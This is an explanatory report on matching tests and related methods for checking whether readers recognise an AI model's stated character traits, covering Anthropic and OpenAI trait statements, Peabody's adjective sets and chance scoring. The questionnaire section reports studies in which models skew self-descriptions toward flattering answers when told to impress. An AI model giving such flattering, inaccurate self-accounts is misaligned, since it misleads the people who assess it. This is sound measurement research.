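# Forced-choice matching tests as evidence for a language model's stated character

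## What is a matching test, and what is it meant to show?

A forced-choice matching test checks descriptions of character against samples of behaviour. A judge receives several texts and a fixed list of descriptions, and must match the texts to the descriptions. Psychologists tried the method on people in the 1930s, and researchers now use versions of it on language models, the programs behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Developers describe these assistants in words usually used for people, such as "curious", "warm" and "direct". A matching test is one way to find out whether readers recognise those traits in what the assistants write.

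Suppose a developer states that its assistant is candid, playful, patient and formal. An experimenter takes one request, from a user who has attached a cover letter and wants to know if it is ready to send. The assistant answers four times, each time under an instruction to show one of the four traits. The candid answer opens with the verdict: not ready, because the second paragraph repeats the CV. The playful answer reaches the same complaint by way of a joke. The patient answer takes the letter a paragraph at a time and offers to go over any of it again, and the formal answer has no contractions and reads like a memo. The experimenter removes the labels, shuffles the texts and hands them to twenty readers along with the four adjectives, each of which a reader may use once. A reader who pairs everything as the experimenter intended scores four. (A reader who guesses will get one right on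 average.)

The four *trait adjectives* make up the assistant's *stated character*, the traits that a developer, an experimenter or a prompt ascribes to it. For any one text, the adjective the experimenter intended is the right answer, and the other three are *distractors*.

If most readers score four, the texts differ, and readers can use these words to tell them apart. This doesn't show that the words are true of the assistant, which is what the developer would like to conclude. The assistant was told to sound that way in each text, so readers could get a perfect score even if the assistant is none of these things when nobody asks it to be.

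### Where stated characters come from

Anthropic, which develops Claude, gave an early public account of how a developer writes a character in *Claude's Character* (2024). It named "curiosity, open-mindedness, and thoughtfulness" as examples of the traits it wanted. Its staff wrote a list of traits, many of them as first-person sentences, such as "I don't just say what I think [people] want to hear". Claude then generated user messages relevant to each trait, wrote several replies to each message with the traits in view, and ranked its replies by how well they fitted the traits. Anthropic used the rankings to train a preference model, a second model that scores replies, and used those scores to train Claude further. Anthropic said its researchers closely checked how each trait changed the model's behaviour, but it did not describe the checks.

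The current statement is much longer. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) sets out the values and behaviour the company intends for Claude. One sentence comes close to a list of traits: "an intellectual curiosity", "warmth and care", "a playful wit balanced with substance and depth", "directness and confidence". Several of these are qualified. Claude's wit should be balanced with substance, for example, and its directness with openness to other views. Anthropic also expects the tone to vary, more playful in casual conversation and more precise in technical work. A tester who reduces all this to "playful" and "direct" leaves out much of what Anthropic stated.

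Someone has to condense the stated character into a short description, and the result depends on who does it. The blog post *Listing the virtues from Claude’s “Constitution”* is one reader's attempt. Its list includes curiosity, humility, boldness, foresight and "parrhesia", which the post explains as occasionally telling unwelcome truths. A tester might well turn that last item into "candid", but "blunt" would also fit, and readers would probably respond to it differently.

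OpenAI has moved the other way. An earlier edition of its Model Spec, the public description of how it wants its models to behave, covered manner as well as conduct, and OpenAI summarised the default conversational style as "warm, empathetic, and helpful". The edition of October 29, 2026, announced in OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, is organised around five values. CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* lists them as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that OpenAI removed most of the detailed guidance on style because it wants the form of an answer to follow each user's preferences. The change may be smaller than it sounds, since Mowshowitz (2026) compared the editions in *OpenAI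 Updates Its Model Spec* and found them similar in philosophy and practice. Still, a tester who wants trait adjectives from OpenAI will now find more of them in the product than in the Spec.

ChatGPT's settings let a user choose a personality, which OpenAI defines as the style and tone of its replies. Besides the default there are six, each with its own trait words:

| Setting | OpenAI's description |
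|---|---|
| Professional | "Polished and precise" |
| Friendly | "Warm and chatty" |
| Candid | "Direct and encouraging" |
| Quirky | "Playful and imaginative" |
| Efficient | "Concise and plain" |
| Cynical | "Sarcastic and dry" |

OpenAI added the Professional, Candid and Quirky personalities to ChatGPT with the GPT-5.1 model. About a month later, it let users turn warmth and enthusiasm up or down, according to Engadget's *You can now tweak how warm and enthusiastic ChatGPT's responses are*. Users therefore partly choose ChatGPT's stated character.

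OpenAI also publishes sample replies to nine requests under every setting, which could almost serve as a matching test. Asked whether ants farm fungi, ChatGPT under Efficient names the tribe of ants and describes the process in four flat sentences. Under Cynical, it covers much the same biology and ends by remarking that most humans can't keep a houseplant alive for three weeks. Few readers would confuse the two. The three coding requests give readers much less to go on, because the samples differ only in the lines that introduce the code, and two of the three Efficient samples have no introduction. OpenAI warns users that the personality does not carry over to every piece of code, email or résumé they ask for, so describing ChatGPT under Quirky as "playful" is not a claim about the Python it writes.

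Experimenters also write stated characters, sometimes in one line of a prompt, as in the cover-letter example. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) trained eleven characters into three small models whose weights are public. For each character they wrote by hand a "constitution" of about ten first-person assertions. The humorous one includes a willingness to "gently tease or use playful banter", and another, which they call *flourishing*, describes a candid assistant that tells hard truths. They call the result a *persona*, the character that a model presents in conversation, whether it comes from training, from a prompt or from neither in particular. An experimenter who writes the character has an advantage over an outsider who tests a commercial assistant, because the full intended character is written down before the model produces any text.

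None of these sources is evidence that the description fits, and the developers agree that this has to be checked. Anthropic writes that various aspects of Claude's character and conduct will likely not match its vision, and CNA reports that OpenAI has made a similar admission about its current models and the new Spec. In Harvard Gazette's *One effort to safeguard humanity* (2026), Neerav Kingsland of the Anthropic Institute, the company's internal think tank, conceded that Claude does not always follow its constitution.

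### Three procedures that share a name

"Forced choice" means only that the person or model answering must pick from the given options. Researchers use the phrase for procedures that measure quite different things.

In a **matching test**, a judge pairs outputs with adjectives. The judge may be a person or a *model judge*, a language model that classifies or rates another model's outputs. The experimenter has an answer key because they know which trait each output was meant to show.

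In a **revealed-preference test**, the model under study chooses between two traits, and a judge infers the choice from the model's behavior. Maiya and colleagues used a system prompt, a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, to tell a model to embody one of two traits, such as *pedantic* or *supportive*, without saying which it had chosen. They drew the traits at random from a list of about 150 single words. The model then answered a request that a real user had once sent to a chatbot, and a model judge read the answer and named the trait. The judge's verdicts are not checked against an answer key. Instead, verdicts from thousands of pairings are used to rank the traits by how readily the model seems to adopt them. The test was designed this way because earlier studies had found only a weak correlation between what models report about their own personality and what people perceive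 in them.

In a **forced-choice questionnaire**, the respondent describes itself by choosing among statements. Psychologists designed the format for people, mainly those with a reason to look good, such as job applicants. On an ordinary scale, an applicant can agree strongly with every flattering statement. To counter this, Li, Wu and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Forced-Choice Neural Cognitive Diagnostic Model of Personality Testing*, the questionnaire groups statements of similar *social desirability* (how favourable they sound, apart from what they describe) into blocks, and the respondent must choose within each block. The three common formats are PICK (choose the statement that fits best), RANK (put them all in order) and MOLE (choose the one that fits most and the one that fits least).

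The remedy has a price, and the arithmetic is easy to follow. One of the datasets that Li and colleagues used has sixty statements in twenty blocks of three, which 372 people put in order. In the RANK format the best-fitting statement in a block of three earns 3 points, the next earns 2 and the last earns 1. Every block therefore hands out six points, and every respondent ends with

20 × (3 + 2 + 1) = 120

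points in all, whoever they are. A person can score higher on sociability only by scoring lower on something else. Psychologists call such a score *ipsative*: it ranks traits within one respondent and gives no absolute level. (More elaborate statistical models, including the one Li and colleagues propose, try to recover scores that allow comparison between people.)

This report is about matching tests and revealed-preference tests. It includes questionnaires only for comparison, because they record a model's account of itself and don't require a judge to recognise anything in its behaviour. The cover-letter test is still somewhat ipsative, as the questionnaires are. A reader who has assigned "candid" to one text cannot assign it to another, even if both are candid, and must assign it to one of them even if none is.

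Developers' own checks mostly use grading instead. *SpecEval* (2025) is an automated audit of sixteen models against more than a hundred statements from their providers' published guidelines. In one example, the judging model marks GPT-4.1 down for making unrealistic guarantees when it should be "rationally optimistic". Guo and Wolfe (2026), in *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, describe OpenAI's version, which has 596 prompts and covers the whole Spec, including personality and tone. A grading model sees the Spec, the reply and a short rubric, and scores the reply from 1 to 7. The researchers take the median of five scores and count 6 or 7 as compliant. By that measure GPT-5 Thinking complied 89% of the time and the older GPT-4o 72%, although Guo and Wolfe caution against taking the absolute figures too seriously.

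A grader told to check whether a reply is candid may see candour where a reader without the hint would have said "rude". A matching test guards against some of this bias by hiding the intended answer, provided "rude" is among the options. But unlike grading, matching involves no judgment of whether a reply is candid enough, so the most candid of four evasive texts will still be matched with "candid".

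### Vernon's matching method

In the early 1930s, the British psychologist Philip Vernon worked at Harvard with Gordon Allport, one of the founders of personality psychology, on whether character shows in a person's movements and handwriting. Part of the evidence in their book *Studies in Expressive Movement* (1933) came from matching tests. A judge received a few character sketches and an equal number of handwriting specimens from the same people, and tried to match each sketch to the right specimen. Drawings, essays or test records could replace the handwriting. Vernon reviewed the method in 1936, in "The Matching Method Applied to Investigations of Personality".

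Matching appealed to psychologists who shared Allport's outlook because it let them study a personality as a whole. The usual alternative was to measure traits one at a time and correlate them, which they thought broke up what they wanted to study. In a matching test, a judge could read in a sketch that somebody was generous but touchy about money, and use all of that at once.

The same feature explains much of why psychologists largely gave the method up. Correct matches show only that something in the sketches corresponds to something in the specimens. A judge might correctly pair the sketch of an elderly schoolmistress with the neat, old-fashioned hand without having detected any trait of character. The score also depends on who else is in the set, because five very different people are easier to sort than five similar ones, even if the sketches are equally good. And when each sketch must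 be paired with a different specimen, one wrong pairing forces another (in the cover-letter test a reader can score two or four but never three). Ratings and questionnaires gave each person a separate number on each trait, which was far easier to compare with other data, and personality research came to rely on them.

Replacing the sketch with a single adjective partly fixes this, because the experimenter at least learns which word was matched to which text. But the schoolmistress problem remains, as OpenAI's sample replies show. Six of the nine Quirky replies include an emoji, compared with one of the fifty-four entries under the other settings and the default. A judge who noticed only the emoji could pick out Quirky most of the time.

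### Reliability, agreement, accuracy and construct validity

Discussions of such tests go wrong when people mistake one kind of success for another, so this section defines four terms, using examples from the cover-letter test.

*Reliability* is the degree to which a measurement gives the same result when repeated. If a reader sorts the four texts, forgets the pairings, and produces the same ones a month later, the readings are reliable, though they may still be wrong.

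*Agreement* is the degree to which different judges give the same answer, right or wrong. If eighteen of the twenty readers attach "patient" to the text that goes through the letter paragraph by paragraph, agreement is high, even if the experimenter meant that text to be the formal one. Psychologists often treat agreement between judges as a form of reliability. The two need separate names here because a model judge can give almost the same answers every time and still differ from every human reader.

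*Accuracy* is the degree to which judges' answers fit an independent criterion, meaning a fact about the output or the system that does not come from the judges' impressions or the experimenter's labels. For "candid", the experimenter could plant five faults in the cover letter and count how many each reply points out. If the reply that judges call candid names four and the others name one or two, the judges are accurate by that criterion. The intended adjective is not an independent criterion because it records what the experimenter asked for, so a matching score of four out of four measures how well the replies conveyed the intention. The count of faults helps to show whether the assistant carried out that intention or only sounded as if it had.

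*Construct validity* is the degree to which evidence supports reading a score as a measure of the trait it is named after. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl established the term in "Construct Validity in Psychological Tests" (1955), which deals with qualities that no single criterion adequately defines. Candour is surely one such quality, since it is more than the number of faults named in a cover letter. They proposed working out what else should be true if the test measures what it claims to, and then checking. If readers' choice of "candid" reflects candour in the assistant, an assistant whose replies are labelled candid should still name faults when the user has just said how proud they are of the letter. It should also admit a mistake of its own. And readers should not choose "candid" for a text merely because its sentences are short. Each prediction that comes true adds some support. A failed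 prediction counts against either the test or the theory of candour behind the prediction, and Cronbach and Meehl were clear that the result alone may not show which.

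## How are the texts, the adjectives and the wrong answers chosen?

An experimenter could get a high score on the cover-letter test without changing the assistant. She could write a request that practically demands candour, collect ten replies, and use the most candid one without removing the words "to be candid". She could then give readers "cruel" as the only alternative to "candid". A colleague could lower the same assistant's score to chance by asking for the boiling point of water and offering "frank" as the alternative. Both might report their results truthfully, but the scores would mean little to anyone who didn't know how they had chosen the materials.

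### Prompts and replies

The cover-letter request invites candour because the user asks for a verdict. When asked to convert a recipe from cups to grams, however, a playful assistant and a formal one may well return the same list. Prompts that invite a trait raise the score because the trait is more likely to appear in the response. Neutral prompts lower the score but test a stronger claim, since a developer who calls an assistant playful presumably means more than that it jokes when asked to. Either choice is defensible if the experimenter limits the conclusion to prompts of that kind.

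Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues (2026), in *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models*, measured how often a persona shows in replies to prompts that weren't designed to elicit it. They instructed Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to adopt one of 36 personas, then compared its replies with those of the uninstructed model on sets of prompts meant to probe the other 35. A language model described the difference for each set, and on average 65% of the sets yielded a description that matched the instructed persona. An instructed character evidently affects much of a model's unrelated text, though far from all of it. The rate would probably be lower for trait adjectives in general, because the researchers had picked personas concrete enough to show in open-ended writing.

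Another of their comparisons shows that the choice of prompts can determine whether an experimenter finds side effects of training. It compared Llama 2 7B with a version that other researchers had trained to forget Harry Potter. On 135 sets of persona prompts, no proposed difference between the two models survived testing. About ten did on 50 sets of prompts that ask a model to continue a text, often about a particular person or thing, and the altered model's continuations were vaguer and less accurate.

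The choice of replies can matter just as much. Suppose an assistant sounds recognisably playful in 30% of its replies. A random reply then has a 30% chance of giving readers anything to recognise. If the experimenter generates ten replies and keeps the most playful, the chance that at least one of them qualifies is

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 0.97.

Replies chosen at random are evidence of what the assistant usually does, whereas hand-picked ones are evidence only of what it can do. A developer's showcase samples may well be hand-picked. The simplest protection against hand-picking is to fix the prompts, the number of replies and a rule for discarding broken ones before anyone reads the texts.

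Even random sampling doesn't help much if there is only one reply for each trait. If twenty readers judge the same playful reply, we may learn a lot about that reply but little about the assistant. It would be better to have each reader judge a different reply. The replies for every trait should also answer the same prompts. If the playful text is about a birthday party and the formal one is about a lease, readers can match them by topic. Pope and colleagues gave both models in each comparison identical prompts and sampling settings for this reason.

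### Cues that give the answer away

Models' replies often include descriptions of their own manner. If a reply begins "I'll be candid with you", a reader can pick the right adjective without reading further. "No sugar-coating" and "honestly" also give away the answer, but a search for "candid" would miss them. The experimenter can delete such phrases or tell the model in advance not to describe its manner. Deletion needs care, because in "I'll be blunt: the second paragraph repeats your CV" only the label should go, and the candid criticism after it should stay. Running the test with and without the phrases can show how much they contribute.

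Length and layout are harder to control because they are sometimes part of the trait. A concise reply, for example, has to be shorter than a chatty one. In other cases they are incidental, and if the candid replies happen to be the shortest, readers may sort by length without noticing. An experimenter could ask for 120 to 150 words of plain prose under every trait, which would remove the cue but also constrain the patient reply, which needs more space. A less intrusive check is to leave the texts unchanged and give the matching task to a simple program that uses only word counts, punctuation and emoji. If the program does as well as the readers, their score is no evidence that they recognised character.

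Experimenters should also remove the model's name. A reader who knows that a text comes from Claude, and has read that Anthropic wants Claude to be curious, has a reason to choose "curious" before reading the text. Pope and colleagues showed their model judge a prompt and a reply from one of the two models, picked at random, without identifying the model. Experimenters also have to check the text of the replies, because assistants sometimes mention their own names or makers.

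### Rival adjectives

Even when the texts stay the same, the word list can change the score a lot. If the options are "candid", "frank", "direct" and "blunt", readers who understand the reply perfectly will still choose different words. Nearly everyone will choose "candid" when the only alternative is "evasive", but they will have shown only that the reply is closer to candour than to evasion.

A word that fits almost any assistant can raise or lower the score, depending on whether readers may use each word more than once. Suppose "helpful" replaces "formal" in the cover-letter list, and the experimenter has the fourth reply written to match. All four replies are helpful. If readers may use each word only once, a reader who correctly places "candid", "playful" and "patient" must give "helpful" to the remaining reply, so the assistant gets a point for helpfulness that nobody needed to detect.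 When words can be reused, readers may also choose "helpful" for the other three replies, which lowers the score.

A rival adjective can also differ from the intended one mainly in how nice it sounds. If readers have to choose between "candid" and "cruel" for the candid reply to the cover letter, someone who has noticed only that the reply seems decent will pick "candid". That impression doesn't help them choose between "candid" and "tactful", because both words are compliments. They have to consider whether the reply stated the fault outright or softened it, which is the trait the experimenter wanted to test.

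### Peabody's sets

Dean Peabody, a psychologist at Swarthmore College, published a way of separating these two ingredients of a trait word in 1967. He arranged adjectives in sets of four, so that what a word describes and how favourable it is vary independently. The standard example concerns money:

| | Spends little | Spends a lot |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | thrifty | generous |
| Unfavourable | stingy | extravagant |

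Two adjectives can differ mainly in the conduct they describe, like "thrifty" and "generous", or mainly in whether they express approval, like "thrifty" and "stingy". Most familiar opposites differ in both ways. Peabody and Goldberg (1989), in *Some Determinants of Factor Structures From Personality-Trait Descriptors*, sorted 571 common trait terms into categories and found that they could generally pair a category with one opposite to it in both description and evaluation. Their scales include warm–cold and thorough–careless. So if an experimenter starts with a favorable adjective and writes down the first opposite that comes to mind, that opposite will usually be unfavorable.

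A set for the cover-letter assistant might look like this:

| | Says the unwelcome thing outright | Softens it or leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Favourable | candid | tactful |
| Unfavourable | tactless | evasive |

Now imagine two readers of the candid reply. One has noticed only that it is likeable, and the other only that it is outspoken. Their expected scores depend on which word the experimenter puts beside "candid":

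| Choice offered | Notices only that it is likeable | Notices only that it is outspoken |
|---|---|---|
| candid or tactless | 100% | 50% |
| candid or evasive | 100% | 100% |
| candid or tactful | 50% | 100% |

"Cruel" works like "tactless" here, since a cruel reply to the letter would also be outspoken. Only "tactful" identifies a reader who has formed just a pleasant impression. The test is imperfect because a good reply can name the fault both plainly and kindly, and readers may then split between two accurate words.

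If readers can give ratings, an experimenter can separate the ingredients arithmetically. *Gender stereotypes in leadership*, which applies Peabody's method to people's ideas of male and female leaders, explains that it combines two scales, one running from extravagant to thrifty and the other from stingy to generous. For the assistant, let *x* be a rating from −3 (evasive) to +3 (candid) and *y* a rating from −3 (tactless) to +3 (tactful). Then

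favourability = (*x* + *y*) / 2

outspokenness = (*x* − *y*) / 2.

A reader who gives +2 on both scales scores 2 for favourability and 0 for outspokenness. She likes the reply but has told us nothing about its candour. A reader who gives +2 on the first scale and −1 on the second scores 0.5 for favourability and 1.5 for outspokenness. A test with only the first scale would have treated these two readers alike, because both placed the reply equally close to "candid".

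Psychologists disagreed about how much evaluation and description each contribute to ordinary judgements of people. Peabody (1970), in *Evaluative And Descriptive Aspects In Personality Perception*, re-examined the evidence, including other researchers' data, and concluded that the two matter about equally in how traits go together, but that description matters more when the words are closely related in what they describe. That is mildly encouraging for a choice between "candid" and "tactful", which are about the same behaviour.

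The distinction also helps when two groups of readers disagree. In *Group Judgments In The Philippines*, Peabody (1968) had Filipinos and Chinese residents of the Philippines judge their own and other national groups on 14 pairs of scales. They tended to agree about what each group was like but disagree about how good it was. Similarly, one group of readers might call the assistant's cover-letter reply candid while another calls it tactless. If the list includes "candid" but not "tactless", the second group has to choose a word about something else, and the experimenter will conclude that they missed the trait.

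Not every trait fits into such a set. According to *Personality Dimensions Through Trait Inferences* (1984), Peabody's extension of the original study, the 1967 selection omitted adjectives whose description and evaluation he could not separate. These included words about achievement and affiliation, which is a problem because developers like to claim that their models are "warm" and "friendly". One could try "warm" and "reserved" against "gushing" and "cold", though "reserved" is less favourable than "warm". It is hard to think of any favourable opposite for "helpful".

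Favourability can also affect the results through the choice of texts. In Peabody and Goldberg's study, 126 students rated a peer they liked and a peer they did not. The agreeableness factor, the group of scales that includes warm–cold, accounted for 23% of all the variation in the ratings when both kinds of peer were analysed together, but only 13% among liked peers and 11% among the others. By the same reasoning, one disagreeable reply in a set of four gives readers an easy way to sort the replies, even if the word list is well balanced.

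### Evidence from questionnaires

Evidence that favourability sways language models comes mainly from self-report questionnaires. In *Decoding LLM Personality Measurement*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) gave six models 120 statements covering the "Big Five" personality dimensions: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. In one version, the models rated their agreement with each statement from 1 to 7. In the forced-choice version, they ranked statements in blocks of three. The statements in each block came from different dimensions and had desirability ratings within two points of one another on a ten-point scale. Conscientiousness and agreeableness scored nearly the same on the agreement scale. In the forced-choice version, conscientiousness scored higher than agreeableness for most models, and extraversion scored much lower.

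The researchers also report an index of consistency, which ran from 0.784 to 0.928 for forced choice and from 0.333 to 0.853 for agreement. The gap between these ranges isn't an effect size, because the two indices measure different things. The agreement index falls when a model endorses both a statement and its reverse. A model that gives 6 out of 7 to claims of both tidiness and untidiness would score about 0.43. The forced-choice index records how often a model keeps two statements in the same order across all six possible arrangements of a block. It cannot fall below 0.5, and a model that ranked at random would average about 0.66. So the study gives some reason to think that models rank fairly steadily, and that close alternatives bring out differences that an agreement scale hides. It doesn't measure how much desirability distorts the answers.

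Okada, Furukawa and Bunji (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, came closer to measuring that. They wrote 50 personas with known Big Five profiles and had nine models answer as each one, once when told to be honest and once when told to make the best possible impression. The models rated 60 statements one at a time and also compared them in 30 pairs. The statements in each pair came from different dimensions but were almost equally desirable. For example, "Have a sharp tongue" and "Retreat from others" scored 2.58 and 2.62 for desirability on a scale from 1 to 9. The largest gap in any pair was 0.18.

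Their effect size is the average shift between the honest and the flattering answers, divided by the standard deviation of that shift across the personas. They treat values up to 0.2 as negligible and values above 0.5 as a reason to avoid the format. With single ratings, every model shifted in the desirable direction on all five dimensions, and most had an overall effect above 0.5. The matched pairs reduced the effect for every model, usually to below 0.5 and often to near zero, but a few models still shifted noticeably.

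Single ratings often recovered the personas' true profiles better than matched pairs did, though with pairs the correlation between true and estimated traits was still 0.5 or above for most models. Okada and colleagues point out that part of the difference may be because 60 ratings contain more information than 30 comparisons.

The size of the effect doesn't carry over to matching tests. The models in this experiment were describing an assigned persona and had been told to look good, while a judge in a matching test is describing somebody else's text and has no such motive. But matching tests share a weakness with this experiment, because whenever one option sounds better than the other, a respondent can choose between them without considering the trait. People show a similar tendency when they describe others. Lott, Lott and colleagues (1970), in *Personality-trait descriptions of differentially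 liked persons*, found that the words people chose for acquaintances they liked, disliked or felt neutral about differed significantly in how likeable the words were. A good first impression could similarly lead a reader to choose "candid" (the halo effect, which belongs with the evidence on lay readers).

Safety training may also make a model judge avoid unpleasant words. Li and colleagues noticed that statements such as "insult people" can trigger a model's safety training and produce a low rating regardless of the model's other answers. A judge choosing between "candid" and "cruel" might avoid "cruel" for the same reason, and the experimenter would mistake this for recognition of candour.

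Okada and colleagues also had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro rate the desirability of 100 trait adjectives, and both models' ratings correlated at 0.95 with published human ratings. An experimenter building a list can therefore easily use a model to check whether "candid" and "tactful" are about equally flattering. However, the raters were judging traits in an adult person, and people may value some traits, such as "ambitious", differently in an assistant.

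### "None of these" and free description

An experimenter can also let readers reject the whole list. Suppose half the readers recognise the intended trait in a reply and the other half have no idea. If each must choose one of four adjectives, a quarter of the second half will be right by luck, and the expected score is

0.5 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 62.5%.

If the experimenter adds a "none of these" option and everyone without an idea chooses it, the score drops to 50%, even though the readers know exactly as much as before. The option also lets them report that all four replies are evasive. However, people differ in how sure they want to be before they commit to an answer. A cautious reader who half-recognises candour may choose "none of these", and then the score understates what readers can see. It would help to include a few replies that the assistant wrote without any trait instruction. "None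 of these" is a reasonable answer for those replies, so the experimenter can see how often readers attach a trait anyway.

A more open method has readers describe the texts in their own words before they see any list. The list comes later because a reader who has just seen "candid" is more likely to find candour in the next text. Higgins, Rholes and Jones found a similar effect in *Category Accessibility and Impression Formation*. They unobtrusively exposed people to trait words such as "reckless" before having them read about a stranger. Words that could apply to the stranger influenced the descriptions people then gave. Free description shows whether the stated trait would occur to anybody unprompted. It may also turn up traits that no developer would have listed, such as "long-winded".

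Pope and colleagues used language models both to write free descriptions and to test them blind. A language model reads about 20 pairs of replies, each pair answering the same prompt, with one reply from the original model and one from the altered model. It then describes how the two models differ. A model judge receives that description and a single new reply, and gives a score from 0 to 100 for which model the reply better fits. The researchers keep a description only if the scores separate the two models by more than chance would explain, after correcting for the number of descriptions they test. They report the separation as an AUC, the probability that a random reply from one model scores on the correct side of a random reply from the other. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

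In the experiment with injected personas, an average of 34.6 out of 35 descriptions passed. At least one of them matched the injected persona in every run, though one success in 35 is a lenient standard. Descriptions that matched had an average AUC of 0.96 on new replies to the same kind of prompt. Those that did not match still reached 0.90, usually because they described a related but less specific trait. A judge with the wrong description could therefore sort the replies nearly as well as a judge with the right one, which is a serious concern for matching tests. The gap was wider on other kinds of prompt, at 0.92 against 0.82, so trying a description on new topics is a somewhat better check of whether it names the right trait.

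The descriptions also tend to bundle several differences together. One account of a model trained on another model's step-by-step reasoning mentions its reasoning style, its ethical caveats and its transparency in a single sentence, and the judge may have relied on any of them. A list of single adjectives avoids this and is easier to score. With free descriptions, somebody has to decide afterwards whether "blunt" counts as a success when the intended word was "candid". With a Peabody set, the experimenter can give partial credit on a stated principle, because "blunt" describes the same behaviour as "candid" and differs mainly in expressing less approval.

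## How is a matching test scored, and what counts as chance?

A reader who matches two of the four cover-letter replies to their intended adjectives scores twice the guessing average, but a quarter of guessers would also get exactly two right. The strength of the evidence depends on the rules for using the adjectives and on the number of readers and texts.

### What a guesser scores

If readers may use an adjective more than once, a reader guessing at random from *k* adjectives has a 1/*k* chance of being right about each reply. With four replies and four adjectives, that gives one correct answer on average. A reader who writes "candid" under all four replies gets exactly one right, provided the set has one reply for each adjective.

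If readers must use each adjective once, those who guess at random still average one correct match, however many items there are. Each of *n* texts has a 1/*n* chance of receiving its own adjective, and *n* × 1/*n* = 1. The pairings constrain one another, but that affects only the spread of scores around the average.

With four texts, there are 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways to match the adjectives to the texts, and someone guessing at random is equally likely to choose any of them.

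- **Four right:** 1 way.
- **Three right:** impossible, because the last adjective has only its own text left to go to.
- **Two right:** 6 ways to choose the two correct texts. The other two must have each other's adjectives, so 6 in all.
- **One right:** 4 ways to choose the correct text. The other three adjectives can all go wrong in 2 ways, so 4 × 2 = 8.
- **None right:** whatever is left, 24 − 1 − 6 − 8 = 9.

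The two rules give the same average but different chances of each score:

| Number right | Each adjective used once | Adjectives may be reused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9/24 = 37.5% | 31.6% |
| 1 | 8/24 = 33.3% | 42.2% |
| 2 | 6/24 = 25.0% | 21.1% |
| 3 | 0 | 4.7% |
| 4 | 1/24 = 4.2% | 0.4% |

A single reader's perfect score therefore only just passes the conventional 5% threshold for statistical significance if each word can be used only once. If readers may reuse words, a perfect score is about ten times less likely to occur by chance.

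For larger sets, the chance of exactly *m* correct matches out of *n* is

P(*m*) = (1/*m*!) × (1 − 1/1! + 1/2! − 1/3! + … ± 1/(*n* − *m*)!).

In *On statistical deficiency*, Nelson (2020) traces the problem to a 1713 book by the mathematician Montmort. It is usually described in terms of party guests who get their hats back at random. The probabilities change little once the party has more than a few guests, and the chance that nobody gets the right hat is close to 37% for seven guests or seven thousand. Four or more correct matches are significant at the 5% level, whatever the size of the set.

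Evans (2022), in *Scores from matching things*, describes two therapists who tried to match six members of a prison therapy group to plots, each drawn from one member's own way of describing people. Using plots made before therapy, both therapists got four of the six right. A guesser would get at least four right about 2% of the time. Using plots made afterwards, one therapist got all six right and the other got three. Three is a weaker result than it may seem, because a guesser would do at least as well nearly 8% of the time.

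In 1934, D. W. Chapman published a table of the probabilities of making correct matchings by chance. Vernon, in *The evaluation of the matching method* (1936), recommended the table when there are few judges and few correct matchings, and the investigator only wants to know whether the result beats chance. Spitz, in *Het matchen in de psychologie* (1953), extended the test to repeated matchings, with a table for sets of three and up to thirty repetitions.

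A guesser's score has an average of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. If the twenty readers of the cover-letter test all guessed independently, their total would average 20, with a standard deviation of √20 ≈ 4.5. A total of 30 is an average of only 1.5 each, but independent guessing would produce a total at least that high about 2% of the time.

The once-only rule also inflates the scores of readers who recognise some of the texts. Someone who is sure of one text and guesses the other three will get one of those three right on average, for an average score of two. Someone who is sure of two will average three. An average of two out of four may therefore reflect real recognition of only one text. Adding spare adjectives that fit none of the texts reduces the number of extra matches gained by guessing. With six adjectives for four texts, someone guessing throughout averages 4/6 of a match and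 has a 1 in 360 chance of a perfect score. A score of exactly three also becomes possible.

Adding more texts and adjectives to one large set may help less than expected. Nelson imagines a researcher who ranks pet owners by attractiveness, ranks their pets separately, and counts the owners whose rank equals their pet's. With 100 pairs and a true correlation of 0.277, an ordinary correlation test would detect the relationship 80% of the time, but the count of exact matches would detect it only 5% of the time. The count ignores near misses, and its random variation doesn't shrink as the set grows. Trait adjectives have no ranks, so these percentages don't apply to them. But a list of forty adjectives would contain many near-synonyms, and a reader who chose "frank" where the experimenter wanted "candid" would score nothing. Giving the same readers several small sets is probably better.

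### A good total with a failed adjective in it

A *confusion matrix* shows how often readers gave each adjective to the replies written to show each trait. The figures below are invented, for a test in which readers made 100 judgements of the replies for each trait and could use an adjective more than once.

| Intended trait | "candid" | "playful" | "patient" | "formal" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candid | 70 | 5 | 15 | 10 |
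| Playful | 5 | 85 | 5 | 5 |
| Patient | 25 | 10 | 40 | 25 |
| Formal | 15 | 0 | 25 | 60 |

The correct answers lie on the diagonal. They add up to 255 out of 400, a matching score of 63.75%. (Statisticians call this figure accuracy, but here it measures only fit with the experimenter's labels.)

Researchers often report Cohen's kappa as well, a statistic that corrects for matches expected by chance:

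κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed proportion of matches, and *p*ₑ is the proportion one would expect if readers used each word as often as they did but without regard to the texts. Readers chose "candid" 115 times, "playful" 100, "patient" 85 and "formal" 100. Since each trait accounts for a quarter of the texts, a quarter of those choices would land correctly anyway, so *p*ₑ = 0.25 and

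κ = (0.6375 − 0.25) / 0.75 ≈ 0.52.

The readers' score is about halfway between chance and perfect. A developer might reasonably be pleased with that and report that readers recognise the assistant as candid, playful, patient and formal.

The "patient" row doesn't support the claim. Readers named those texts correctly only 40% of the time, which is better than the 25% expected from guessing, but they usually chose another word, including "candid" and "formal" 25 times each. The word "patient" was also unreliable when readers chose it, since only 40 of its 85 uses were for patient texts. The playful replies raise the total. If readers had guessed at the patient texts and named the other three kinds correctly about 77% of the time, the total would still have been 63.75% and kappa 0.52.

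A total well above chance doesn't show that judges can identify every item. In *Stereotypes*, an early study of judgements from photographs, 141 students tried to identify people from their portraits. They made 337 correct identifications out of 1,224, about double the 168 or so expected by chance. Yet they scored at or below chance on three of the portraits, including that of the Soviet envoy Krassin.

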